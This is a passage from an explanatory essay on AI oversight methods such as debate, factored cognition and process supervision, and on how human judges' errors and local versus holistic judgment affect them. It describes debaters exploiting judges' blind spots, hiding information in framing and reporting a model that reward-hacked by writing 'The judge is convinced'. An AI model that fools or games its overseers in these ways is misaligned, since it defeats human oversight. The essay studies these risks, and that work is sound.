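# Local Checks and Whole Judgments: Do AI Oversight Methods Fit the Way People Judge Arguments?

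## What debate, factored cognition and step checking ask of a judge

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check on their own. Several of its methods split an AI system's argument into small claims, because a person can often judge a small claim without knowing the subject. These methods differ a good deal in how much they depend on the person's verdicts on the small claims adding up to a sound verdict on the whole argument. Some show the judge little more than one small claim, while others let the judge read everything.

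### Why supervisors need help

Developers train AI models partly on human judgments, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when raters can't, RLHF teaches a model only to sound truthful.

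Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image, and the AI system can copy the demonstration. A person cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge them on sight. A third kind of task produces work whose flaws are too subtle for the person to notice. An AI system could point out these flaws, but its criticism may itself have flaws the person cannot see, and so may a criticism of that criticism.

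*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example. An AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science and submits a paper. Nobody told it not to compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and write up the most surprising one. If it did, even an expert would have trouble telling from the paper.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do such checking by collecting 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive behavior by AI systems. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, and one of Anthropic's Sonnet models was right 65.3% of the time. The researchers picked tasks that models find hard, so the similar scores are weak evidence about AI in general. People and the model failed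 on different items, so people should be useful as a check. But when the model offered raters three candidate answers with reasons, their accuracy on the items that the model got wrong on its own was 20.6%, against 36.7% without help. When a Gemini model instead divided the task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident of, the figure was 21.8%, against 36.2% without help. These comparisons are observational and do not prove that the help lowered accuracy, but they suggest that a supervisor needs help that does more than repackage the model's opinion.

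Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list five bottlenecks in human supervision, including limited attention, limited expertise, and judgment that is biased and sensitive to context. Splitting an argument into pieces reduces the attention and expertise a judge needs, but it also changes the context, which may distort their judgment.

### Debate, consultancy, factored cognition and process supervision

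Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed debate. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge picks the one who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, one debater recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other recommends Bali. The Alaska side objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters don't list beaches, temperatures and air fares, because each chooses the line of argument most likely to hold up. A single line of argument between two strong opponents is therefore evidence about all the lines they left out.

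That example is a whole-transcript debate, because the judge reads every turn before deciding. In a recursive debate, the debaters split a claim repeatedly, follow one disputed part down, and leave the judge to rule on the last small claim, called the leaf. Irving and colleagues illustrated this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half, perhaps 16 up to 50 and 10 above. Bob knows that the lower half has only 15, so he challenges that figure and Alice has to split it again. After six or seven splits, she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 49 is prime. The judge only has to check that each pair of figures adds up and then divide 49 by 7, without ever counting the primes.

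Li and colleagues extend the procedure to claims that are less clear-cut than arithmetic. Their version has guarantees from complexity theory that hold under certain assumptions about the judge. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob either picks one to pursue or shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses. After a fixed number of rounds, a human evaluates the subclaim they have reached.

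Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. The judge can question the adviser, but there is no opponent. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the expert sometimes actively tries to mislead. Their judges answered questions about short stories they had not read. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and the adviser could quote at most 500 characters per turn. Each debater in the matching debates could quote half as much, so judges in both settings could see up to the same amount of the story per round. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes the experiments so far as showing that judges do worse with such an adviser than with two debaters.

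Factored cognition, which began as a project of the non-profit research group Ought, means solving or judging a hard problem by dividing it among workers who each see only a small part. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment about what you could find out in 15 minutes at a computer if you could hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes and can call on 100 more, so two layers give you about 10,000 assistants. In a May 2018 talk, also called *Factored Cognition*, Ought described a version for real people. Each worker gets one question in an isolated workspace, may send subquestions to other workers, and sees only what comes back. An AI system then learns to imitate the recorded steps. This is a central component of iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems on human reasoning strengthened by repeated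 delegation.

Ought's stated aim was to capture a way of reasoning that people would endorse, and it did not suppose that people ordinarily think like this. The talk left open how much of thinking can be divided up. One hard case was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook, because a reader who has worked through the earlier chapters has concepts and habits that no newcomer can acquire in 15 minutes.

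In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) applied the idea to judging arguments instead of answering questions. An expert lays out an argument as a claim tree, with a main claim, subclaims that support it and quotations that support the subclaims. Different people then judge the steps without seeing the rest of the tree. Ought combined their verdicts with a weakest-link rule, under which the argument passes only if every step passes.

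Process supervision means training or grading an AI system on the steps of its reasoning, not only on its final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) credits Uesato and colleagues with comparing it in 2022 to outcome supervision, which grades only the result. At OpenAI, Lightman's team had people mark each step of a model's solution to a mathematics problem as positive, negative or neutral. A reward model, which scores another model's work, learned to predict the marks. It scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 0.60. If one of them drops to 10%, the score falls to about 0.06, so a single bad step does nearly as much harm as it would under the weakest-link rule. In a later tutorial, Ought described factored cognition as a prerequisite for supervising language models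 this way, since nobody can supervise reasoning that the model has not made explicit.

### Local and holistic judgment

A local judgment is a verdict on one claim or step, made without reference to the rest of the argument. A holistic judgment is a verdict on a whole argument or body of evidence, based on how its parts fit together. The table shows which kind of judgment each method relies on.

| Method | What the judge sees | The judge's question | How the final verdict comes about |
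|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-transcript debate | Every turn by both debaters | Which debater gave the most true, useful information? | The judge rules on the whole exchange |
| Recursive debate | The leaf, in some versions with the path that led to it | Is this small claim true? | The debater who is right about the leaf wins |
| Consultancy | Every turn by one adviser | Is the adviser's answer correct? | The judge rules on the whole conversation |
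| Factored cognition | One question, plus answers to any subquestions | What is the answer? | Workers pass answers upward until someone can answer the original question |
| Claim tree with isolated judges | One claim, the subclaims or quotations offered for it, and rebuttals | Given this support, how likely is the claim? | The argument passes if every step passes |
| Process supervision | A problem and a solution laid out in steps | Is this step correct and reasonable? | A formula combines the scores of the steps |

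Recursive debate, factored cognition and the claim tree need local judgment to work. Whole-transcript debate and consultancy do not. Ought named this as the main difference between its own method and debate, where judges usually look at everything before they declare a winner. Process supervision is a mixed case, because the labeler marks one step at a time but can see the problem and the earlier steps. Some marks depend on that context. Lightman and colleagues allowed "neutral" for a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion, and a labeler can hardly tell that a suggestion is poor without knowing where the solution is heading.

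So evidence that people are bad at judging claims in isolation would count heavily against recursive debate, but much less against debate judged on the whole transcript. Irving and colleagues raised this difficulty in 2018, imagining a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. In theory the debate still works, but they thought that judging this way "feels less natural" and might make people weaker or more error-prone judges.

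Whole-transcript debate still has a local element. Irving and colleagues intended a debater to win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent had made. Debates can stay short only because of this rule, but the researchers worried that judges would find it unintuitive and would go on believing an emotionally convincing point after seeing that an argument made alongside it was misleading. Such a judge breaks the rule by weighing the case as a whole, as a juror might.

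Recursive debate has had the opposite problem. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report tests with human debaters in which the dishonest side could mislead with a series of claims that were each correct. The honest side had to choose one claim to attack, and none was false. To fix this, they added a holistic question to the local ones in every round, asking which answer is better given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can steer the debate to that question and explain what is misleading. The added question did not help with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither debater can locate.

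### One argument judged twice

In an invented example, three quotations from a book review support the claim that the reviewer thinks the novel is good: "The prose is exquisite," "Every chapter closes on a perfectly turned sentence," and "There is not a comma out of place."

If each quotation goes to a different judge who sees nothing else, each judge reasons that a reviewer who writes like this probably liked the book, and gives the claim a 70% probability. If a step needs 50% to pass, every step passes and so does the claim. Someone who starts from even odds and treats the three verdicts as independent evidence will be more confident, because each quotation multiplies the odds by 7/3 and all three bring them to about 12.7 to 1, or 93%.

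A judge who reads all three quotations together can see that they all praise the sentences, and that none mentions the story, the characters or whether the reviewer enjoyed any of it. If the judge knows how reviewers express politeness, they might put the claim at 40% and reject it. Each of the separate verdicts on the same quotations was reasonable. But the second and third quotations mostly repeat the first, and the reviewer's choice of what to praise is also evidence, which only someone who sees all three can notice.

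Ought's judges saw all the quotations for a subclaim at once, so their pieces were larger than these, but similar problems still occurred. One claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". A reader of the full review could tell that the reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence was scattered through the text and no short rebuttal quotation could convey it. The opposite error is also possible. Ought cites a paragraph about a film's put-upon heroine that is plainly favorable as a whole, although no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality. A judge who sees it one sentence at a time has no good reason to accept a true claim.

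The holistic reader could still be wrong. The imaginary reviewer may have loved the plot and said so in a sentence that nobody quoted, and a reader who goes by overall impression is easier to mislead with selective quotation. But double counting is a real difficulty for debate. Irving and colleagues pointed out that many judgments draw on several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. They suggested that one debater summarize the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They wrote that this works perfectly when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but they were not sure that it works otherwise. The problem is still open. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that debate and related methods may fail on hard research questions because they have no good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

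### Are people good enough as judges?

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust once someone exposes the bias could end up with unbiased verdicts, but one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would reward debaters for confirming it, and training would make them better at it. They offered only an intuition that debate helps above some threshold of ability and does harm below it, and they did not claim to know which side people are on.

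Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people would play both debaters and the judge, with one debater lying, because AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language. The experimenters would need to know the right answer without the judge knowing it. The wrong answer would have to be plausible, and the judge would need at least a few facts to check. Irving and Askell had tried this informally with questions from theoretical computer science. In the first attempt, even the layperson who took part in the debate believed the liar, because of a misunderstanding about what the question meant. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the second attempt, they let a judge ask questions throughout. A judge who misunderstands the question can repeat the mistake in many small rulings, each of which looks fine to everyone else.

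Irving and Askell's open questions included whether good judges can be told from bad ones without knowing the right answers, whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, whether training improves it, and whether some restrictions on debaters would make debates easier to judge. AI systems can now debate without human stand-ins, but research on judges has lagged behind. A call for a 2026 workshop, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, cites Irving and Askell's paper and notes that cognitive science still plays only a limited role in how companies develop the most advanced AI systems.

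## What the theory of debate assumes about the judge

The theoretical case for debate assumes a judge who has little time but is never wrong, and it does not address whether people make good judges. In theory, this ideal judge could learn an enormous amount from two very strong debaters. Later work has reduced how much the judge has to read and how far an argument may depend on a single claim, but most of it still assumes that the judge rules correctly on small claims.

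### A judge with little time who makes no errors

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, which reads the question and the debaters' statements and outputs true or false. H must run in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A question twice as long might take four or eight times as long to judge. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

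How much H can decide depends on how many statements it hears first:

- With no statements, H answers alone. It can solve the problems in the class P, which are those a program can solve in polynomial time.
- With one statement, Alice proposes a solution and H checks it. This covers NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, however hard they are to find. A completed sudoku is quick to check in this way.
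- With two statements, Alice says x and Bob replies with y. Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or "there is an x such that for every y, H accepts".

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew how to write any PSPACE problem as such an alternating chain. When both debaters play their best, Alice chooses the statement for each "there is", Bob chooses the statement for each "for every", and H only evaluates the end of the chain.

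PSPACE includes the problems of playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns and of finding the state of a simulated physical system after exponentially many steps. The debaters can keep halving a dispute about the simulation, as they did with the primes, until they disagree about a single step, but only if the simulation involves no chance.

In this model, what people can learn from AI systems is limited by the systems' strength and our ability to train them, not by the supervisor. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trainable systems to achieve all of PSPACE. The analogy also idealizes the judge. H never tires or loses its place, its ruling on the last statement is correct by definition, and the theorem guarantees nothing if H is wrong even once.

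The 2018 paper's one experiment gives little evidence that debate works this way in practice. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time without debate and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels. A follow-up, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, compared debate with consultancy. With a fixed judge, consultancy got worse as the agents grew more capable, while debate did not. But debate barely beat combining the same judge's guesses over random sets of pixels. The researchers concluded that the opponent mainly discouraged the agents from exploiting the judge, and did not extend the judge's abilities in the way the complexity argument describes.

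### Adding up 1,024 numbers

The halving procedure that settles a dispute about primes works for any long sum. For example, a sheet of paper might list 1,024 handwritten two-digit numbers that add up to 50,000. Alice says the total is 50,006, and the judge has no time to add up the numbers.

Alice has to give a total for each half of the list. She gives 24,600 for the first 512 numbers, which is right, and 25,406 for the other 512, which is 6 too high. Two correct figures would not add up to her total of 50,006, and the judge would notice at once, so a false total always forces her to make a false claim about at least one half. Bob has added up the whole list, so he disputes the second half. Alice then splits that half into two groups of 256, Bob disputes the group with the error, and they repeat this until, after ten rounds, a single number is left. Alice is now committed to saying that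 the 731st number on the list is 47. The judge checks it, sees 41 and rules for Bob.

The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number. Adding up the whole list would have taken 1,023 additions. Twenty rounds would be enough for a list of a million numbers. If Alice had given the right total, she could have given the right figure for every part, and Bob could not have led her to a false claim.

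The procedure relies on Bob knowing where the error is. If he picked halves at random, he would reach number 731 in one debate out of 1,024. This makes debaters with limited computing power vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, and a protocol called prover-estimator debate is one attempt to deal with them.

The procedure also depends on the judge reading the number 41 correctly, because the judge has no other information about whether the total is right. If the judge misreads it, Bob loses even though he argued perfectly for ten rounds.

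### The human as an oracle

Later theory usually treats the human judge as an oracle, a box that takes in a question and returns an answer. In May 2025 Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, wrote this as H: X→ΔY, where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. The distributions allow for a person answering the same question differently at different times.

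A larger computation, M, breaks the original question into a tree, asks the human the questions at the leaves and combines the answers. Running M in full would mean asking the human the questions at every leaf. Irving describes debate as a way to speed this up by letting the debaters choose which branch to follow, which avoids the exponential work of following them all.

A debate can therefore at best reach the verdict that M would have reached with the same human. If the human's answers are biased in the same direction throughout, the full computation may already be unsafe, however well developers train the debaters. In the oracle model, M can handle random slips by asking again and taking the most common answer. Repetition doesn't correct a systematic error, which recurs on the same kind of question. M would have to avoid the error by asking different questions, which Irving thought was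 a lot to require.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide every case correctly, provided that the honest debater plays well. The bits can come from the question or from the debate transcript, which may be far longer than the part the judge reads.

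Their main result is PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}, where n is the length of the question in bits. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE, except that the program may also use a short hint that depends only on the length of the question. So if debate can decide a problem efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to inspect grows only like the logarithm of n. Doubling the length of the question adds a fixed number of bits to the judge's reading.

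The procedure is easiest to follow for a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two bits into one. If a circuit with s gates can compute f, then DQC(f) ≤ log(s) + 3, with the logarithm in base 2. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or gives the position of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads log(s) bits for the position, one bit for Alice's output at that gate, and two bits for its inputs. For a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, the total is 23 bits.

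The judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log(n) bits. Each bit the judge reads can at most double the number of places they might look next, so if they read fewer than log(n) bits, some part of the question could never affect the verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that people could oversee complex tasks with very few judgments. But they count bits, and judging a leaf may be much harder for a person than reading a bit. They also assume that the judge never misreads anything. A judge who misread one of the 20 bits of Bob's position would check a different gate, probably find nothing wrong with it, and rule for Alice. The judge reads only 23 bits out of more than a million, which is about as far from holistic judgment as possible, and has nothing else to go on if one of those bits is misleading.

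### Penalizing fragile arguments

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 limits how much can depend on one small claim. In their example, the debaters agree to accept a statistical assumption if most of the 99 papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 claims are false. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim if he picks one at random. Ten independent tries would find one about 95% of the time.

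Now suppose Alice says exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Bob can win here by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to a single mistake. Li and colleagues consider this a natural rule when each step relies on fuzzy human judgment.

Sensitivity is measured by a number, ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. Bob can always choose subclaims so that his chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66 papers, ρ is 4. If Alice's claim needed all 99 papers to be right, as under a weakest-link rule, ρ would be 99. After d rounds of splitting, Bob's chance of having followed a false claim all the way down is at least 1/ρ^d, so he needs on the order of ρ^d tries. With three rounds and ρ = 4, that is on the order of 64 tries, whereas a full search of the tree would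 cover 970,299 leaves.

Li and colleagues proved that a debate protocol can make honesty each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Prover-estimator debate offered a weaker guarantee, which held on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box. They concluded that further theoretical progress requires dropping that assumption, so theorists will need to describe how people actually judge.

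The protocol makes Alice's conclusion less dependent on any one paper, but it still assumes that the judge rules correctly on each paper. If 17 of the 66 papers use a method whose flaw the judge never recognizes, Bob can easily find those papers, but the judge will accept them all.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even if the verdict is right, the debate may have influenced the judge's views on other matters. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win with many different sets of accurate statements. It can choose which true claims to make, and how to frame and order them, to shape what the judge thinks about something else. For instance, a debater arguing about a drug's safety could win with true evidence that also flatters the manufacturer.

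Holland and colleagues worked out how large this effect could be in an earlier protocol. In that protocol, Alice reports the probability that the next bit of a long computation will be 1. Bob can dispute her figure, but the judge rules against her only if it is off by at least a set margin. Within that margin, she can adjust each report up or down, and the pattern of adjustments can carry information about a hidden question that nobody is debating. Each round carries little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers propose that Bob also check for discrepancies that persist over a series of rounds. This limits how much Alice can adjust her reports, but it gives the judge more work, and the transcript may still reveal other information.

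To settle a dispute about a human judgment, the judge in this protocol puts the same question to the oracle many times, and the model treats each answer as independent. The number of repetitions depends on how sensitive the computation is to small errors, and it exceeds 19 million when the sensitivity constant is set to 1. The researchers chose this figure to make a proof work, and nobody would ask a person anything so many times. But even if someone did, a person with a misconception would give the same wrong answer each time, so the repetition would not reveal the mistake.

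### Should judges report what they believe or enforce the rules?

In the theory, the judge H computes a verdict, but a human judge needs instructions for reaching one. The researcher Abram Demski argued that the obvious instructions fail in one of two ways.

Suppose the judge is told to side with whichever answer they think is more likely. Early in training, both debaters, Alice and Bob, often say false things. If Alice splits a sum into halves, the judge has no reason to believe her figures, so she gains nothing from splitting it. If Bob catches her in an error, that is little evidence that his own total is right, so he may gain nothing either. Late in training, Alice will usually pick the right answer if she answers first, so the judge learns to trust her. Bob's objections will then usually be false, and the judge learns to ignore even the good ones, which leaves Alice with little reason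 to stay honest.

Suppose instead that the judge enforces the rule that the first debater caught in a falsehood loses. The safest strategy is then to say as little as possible. Alice can announce that the total is 92 and refuse to explain. If Bob breaks his own total into parts, he gives her more to attack. A rule that treats every unanswered claim as true is no better, because the debater who speaks last wins.

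Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, replied with the rules OpenAI used in its experiments at the end of 2019. If a debate about X turns up a disagreement about Y, the debaters start a shorter debate about Y, and the judge decides only Y. If nobody challenges a claim, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in the time remaining. A debater who gives reasons therefore beats one who gives none. Christiano argued that if debate works, the side with the better answer wins, so a judge who knows this can follow the rules and still report an honest belief. He said it was still an open question how much a judge should infer when a claim survives a debate of a given length.

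This answers much of Demski's worry about incentives, but it makes the judge's job hard. A judge who is fairly sure that Alice is right about X has to rule against her if she lost on Y. Letting even a sensible opinion of X influence the ruling on Y undermines the recursive debate. Demski had asked whether people could plausibly follow such instructions, whether the debaters are poor or good, and complexity theory can't answer that.

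Developers could make the judge's job easier by using yes-or-no questions and assigning the sides, so that the judge has no reason to favor the first speaker. But many questions have no clear yes-or-no answer, and the debaters might argue about what the question means. Developers could also hide which debater answered first, although a debater might find ways to reveal it.

### When the judge has blind spots

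In the example of the list of 1,024 numbers, the judge might read a carelessly written 1 as a 7. If this affected only three numbers on the list, the judge would still be right 99.7% of the time on numbers picked at random. But Alice can choose a false total that depends on one of those three, for example by claiming that number 731 is 47 when it is really 41. Bob can only win by following the false claim, which takes the debate to number 731. The judge reads it as 47, so Alice wins however often they repeat the debate.

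Irving looked for protocols that could work despite errors like this. He assumed that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions these are. He then added a rule called Bob rejection. Bob chooses a classifier that marks questions on which he distrusts the judge, up to a fraction ε of the questions in μ. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

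If μ gives the 1,024 numbers equal weight and ε is 1%, Bob can mark ten numbers. An honest Bob marks the three that the judge misreads, corrects the one in dispute and wins. A dishonest Bob can also use this rule against a true claim. If Alice correctly says the total is 50,000, he can mark a number and change it. But she can defend the claim that the total is at least 49,000, because changing ten two-digit numbers can't lower it by more than 990. In general, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when she has an argument that would still hold if any ε-fraction of the answers were wrong.

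That may exclude many important claims. One reader of the proposal imagined replacing the human with an oracle that can determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop. In a debate about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny share of all possible questions about programs. Bob could reject all of them, and Alice would lose unless she could prove her claim without the oracle. A debate that depends on a few pieces of specialist knowledge could have the same problem.

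It is also hard to know what ε should be, because the correct answers are often unknown. Developers could give a sample of questions from μ to teams of experts with plenty of time, then count how often the ordinary judge disagrees with them. Or they could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. The second method shows how cautious developers can be while still making useful progress, but not how often the judge is wrong.

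The classifier would usually be too large for Bob to write out. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Cliff says whether he would reject a given question, and the protocol resets him after each answer to keep him consistent. A check on random questions from μ confirms that he does not reject too many. The scheme would require Cliff to have worked out in advance where the judge is likely to go wrong, and Irving was not sure how to avoid this requirement.

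An even bigger difficulty is the choice of μ, which could represent either the questions people ordinarily face or the questions trained debaters bring to the leaves. Debaters could steer almost every debate towards strange questions that make up less than 1% of those people ordinarily face. A judge could get all of these wrong and still be 99% accurate on ordinary questions, so testing judges on ordinary questions gives little evidence of how safe a debate is. Developers can watch trained debaters to see which questions they ask, but they would still have to find out how well people answer those questions.

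Demski suggested that debaters could also deal with errors by using some of their turns to correct the judge. He imagined a judge who approves any travel route that the AI system calls "peaceful" without checking its length. If the judge sees the mistake once someone explains it, a longer debate can fix the problem, though the correction leaves fewer turns for the question itself. In the example of the list, Bob could point out how the writer forms a 1 elsewhere on the page. This would not help a judge who sees only the leaf and so never reads Bob's explanation, or one who would still make the mistake after any explanation.

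### Judge hacking and juries

Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. A debater can learn to do this without understanding psychology, because training rewards whatever wins. If some kinds of leaf reliably produce mistaken rulings, debaters can learn to steer debates toward them. A cruder version has already appeared in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where a model that argued without an opponent learned to write things like "The judge is convinced".

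Voudouris, Witte and Akata analyzed the problem in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. In a talk earlier that year, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris said that debaters can steer arguments towards the judge's "cognitive blind spots". He proposed debate-by-jury, in which several people judge each debate, but called it a partial remedy because a jury can amplify a bias its members share.

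If jurors vote by majority and make their errors independently, a larger jury is more accurate when each juror is right more than half the time and less accurate when each is right less than half the time. If each of three jurors is right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. With eleven jurors this rises to 92%. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time with three jurors and about 25% of the time with eleven.

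Jurors who share a background or read the same misleading argument often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of juries made up of language models, gives a formula for this effect. If K jurors each have an error rate e, and the average correlation between two jurors' errors is ρ̄, the variance of the share who are wrong is e(1−e)[1+(K−1)ρ̄]/K. Three jurors have a third of the variance of one if their errors are uncorrelated, but adding jurors doesn't reduce the variance at all if their errors are perfectly correlated. The study's best jury of three models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

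Debaters can make a jury that looks reliable perform badly by steering debates toward questions that jurors tend to get wrong. Suppose that each juror is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of questions and 10% of the time on the rest, and that their errors are otherwise independent. Each juror is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is right about 97% of the time on the first kind of question and 3% on the second, which averages 74%. That is worse than the 78% for fully independent jurors, but still better than one juror. But if a dishonest debater can steer every debate to the second kind of question, a single judge is right 10% of the time and the jury only 3%.

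So developers would need jurors who make mistakes on different questions, especially those debaters steer towards. Recruiting people with different backgrounds might help, and Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% before a debate to 65.3% after it. But debaters trained against a particular jury could learn to look for the mistakes most of its members share.

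## How acceptable steps can support a false conclusion

A judge who misreads a leaf can make the wrong side win, but small verdicts can also mislead when the judge has no blind spots and every verdict is reasonable. A verdict on one claim doesn't show how that claim is connected to the others. Depending on those connections, the same verdicts can fit a conclusion that is almost certainly true or one that is certainly false.

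### Twenty steps at 95%

Suppose an argument depends on all twenty of its steps, and a careful judge thinks each step is 95% likely to be correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The judge therefore has good reason to reject the conclusion despite having good reason to accept every step.

This argument passes under the weakest-link rule, because every step meets any threshold up to 95%, but it fails if the judge multiplies the probabilities. For the whole argument to reach 95%, the judge would have to be about 99.7% sure of each step. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem with honest arguments about physics. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a small claim for the honest debater to win, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

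Multiplication has its own problem, because the result depends on how finely someone divides the argument. If Alice writes out the same argument in forty steps and the judge still gives each one 95%, the product falls to 13%. A consistent judge would give the smaller steps about 97.5% each. But people may not adjust so precisely, and a judge who sees only one step can't know how large the others are.

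The figure of 36% also assumes that errors in different steps are unrelated. Suppose that all twenty steps rely on readings from one thermometer, that there is a 5% chance it is broken, and that nothing else can go wrong. Then the steps are either all correct or all wrong, and the whole argument is 95% likely to hold. If instead exactly one of the twenty steps is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step is still 95% likely to be correct but the argument is certain to fail. In general, if the steps have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that they all hold is at least 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ), or zero if that is negative, and at most the smallest pᵢ, so the probability of the weakest step is the most optimistic estimate for the whole argument.

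To find the probability that every step is correct, the judge has to multiply the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Barnes and Christiano built this into their rules after finding cases where an honest debater knew that two claims, A and B, could not both be true, but not which was false. If the debater gives each claim 50%, someone who treats them as independent will think there is a 25% chance that both are true. So they asked debaters to give the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones were true. The honest debater can then give A 50% and B 0%. A judge who sees only B can't work out how likely it is if A is true.

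### Chains and convergent evidence

An argument that needs all of its steps fails if any one of them is wrong. Other arguments rest on many weak pieces of evidence, none of which is essential. Suppose a historian wants to know whether an unsigned letter dates from the 1790s or is a later forgery. Ten details of the paper, ink, spelling and so on are each twice as likely if the letter is genuine. If the odds start out even, one detail raises the probability that the letter is genuine to 67%. If the details are independent, all ten raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. If two turn out to be worthless, the odds are still 256 to 1.

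A judge who looked at the ten details separately would give each one 67%. Under a weakest-link rule with a threshold of 70%, every detail would fail, and so would the claim. Multiplying the ten figures, as if the details were links in a chain, would give 1.7%. The individual verdicts are fine, but they describe how far each detail supports the claim, and neither rule suits evidence of that kind.

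When errors tend to occur together, a chain of steps is more reliable than multiplying the probabilities of its steps would imply, but convergent evidence is weaker. A forger who copied a genuine letter might get all ten details right, so the tenth would add little evidence of authenticity to the first. The three quotations from the book review had the same problem. A supervisor therefore has to know how two claims are related, and what kind of argument they belong to, before deciding whether the relation is a reason for more confidence or less.

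Most real arguments mix the two kinds. The historian's claim about the paper might be a chain, running from a watermark to a particular mill to the years the mill operated. If a step in that chain is wrong, the historian loses one detail out of ten. But if the whole case depends on the letter having been in a certain archive in 1805, and it wasn't there, the case fails no matter how many details about the ink are correct.

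### When a majority accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion

Several judges can run into a similar problem even if none of them is uncertain. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) give the example of a court deciding whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it.

| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
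|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
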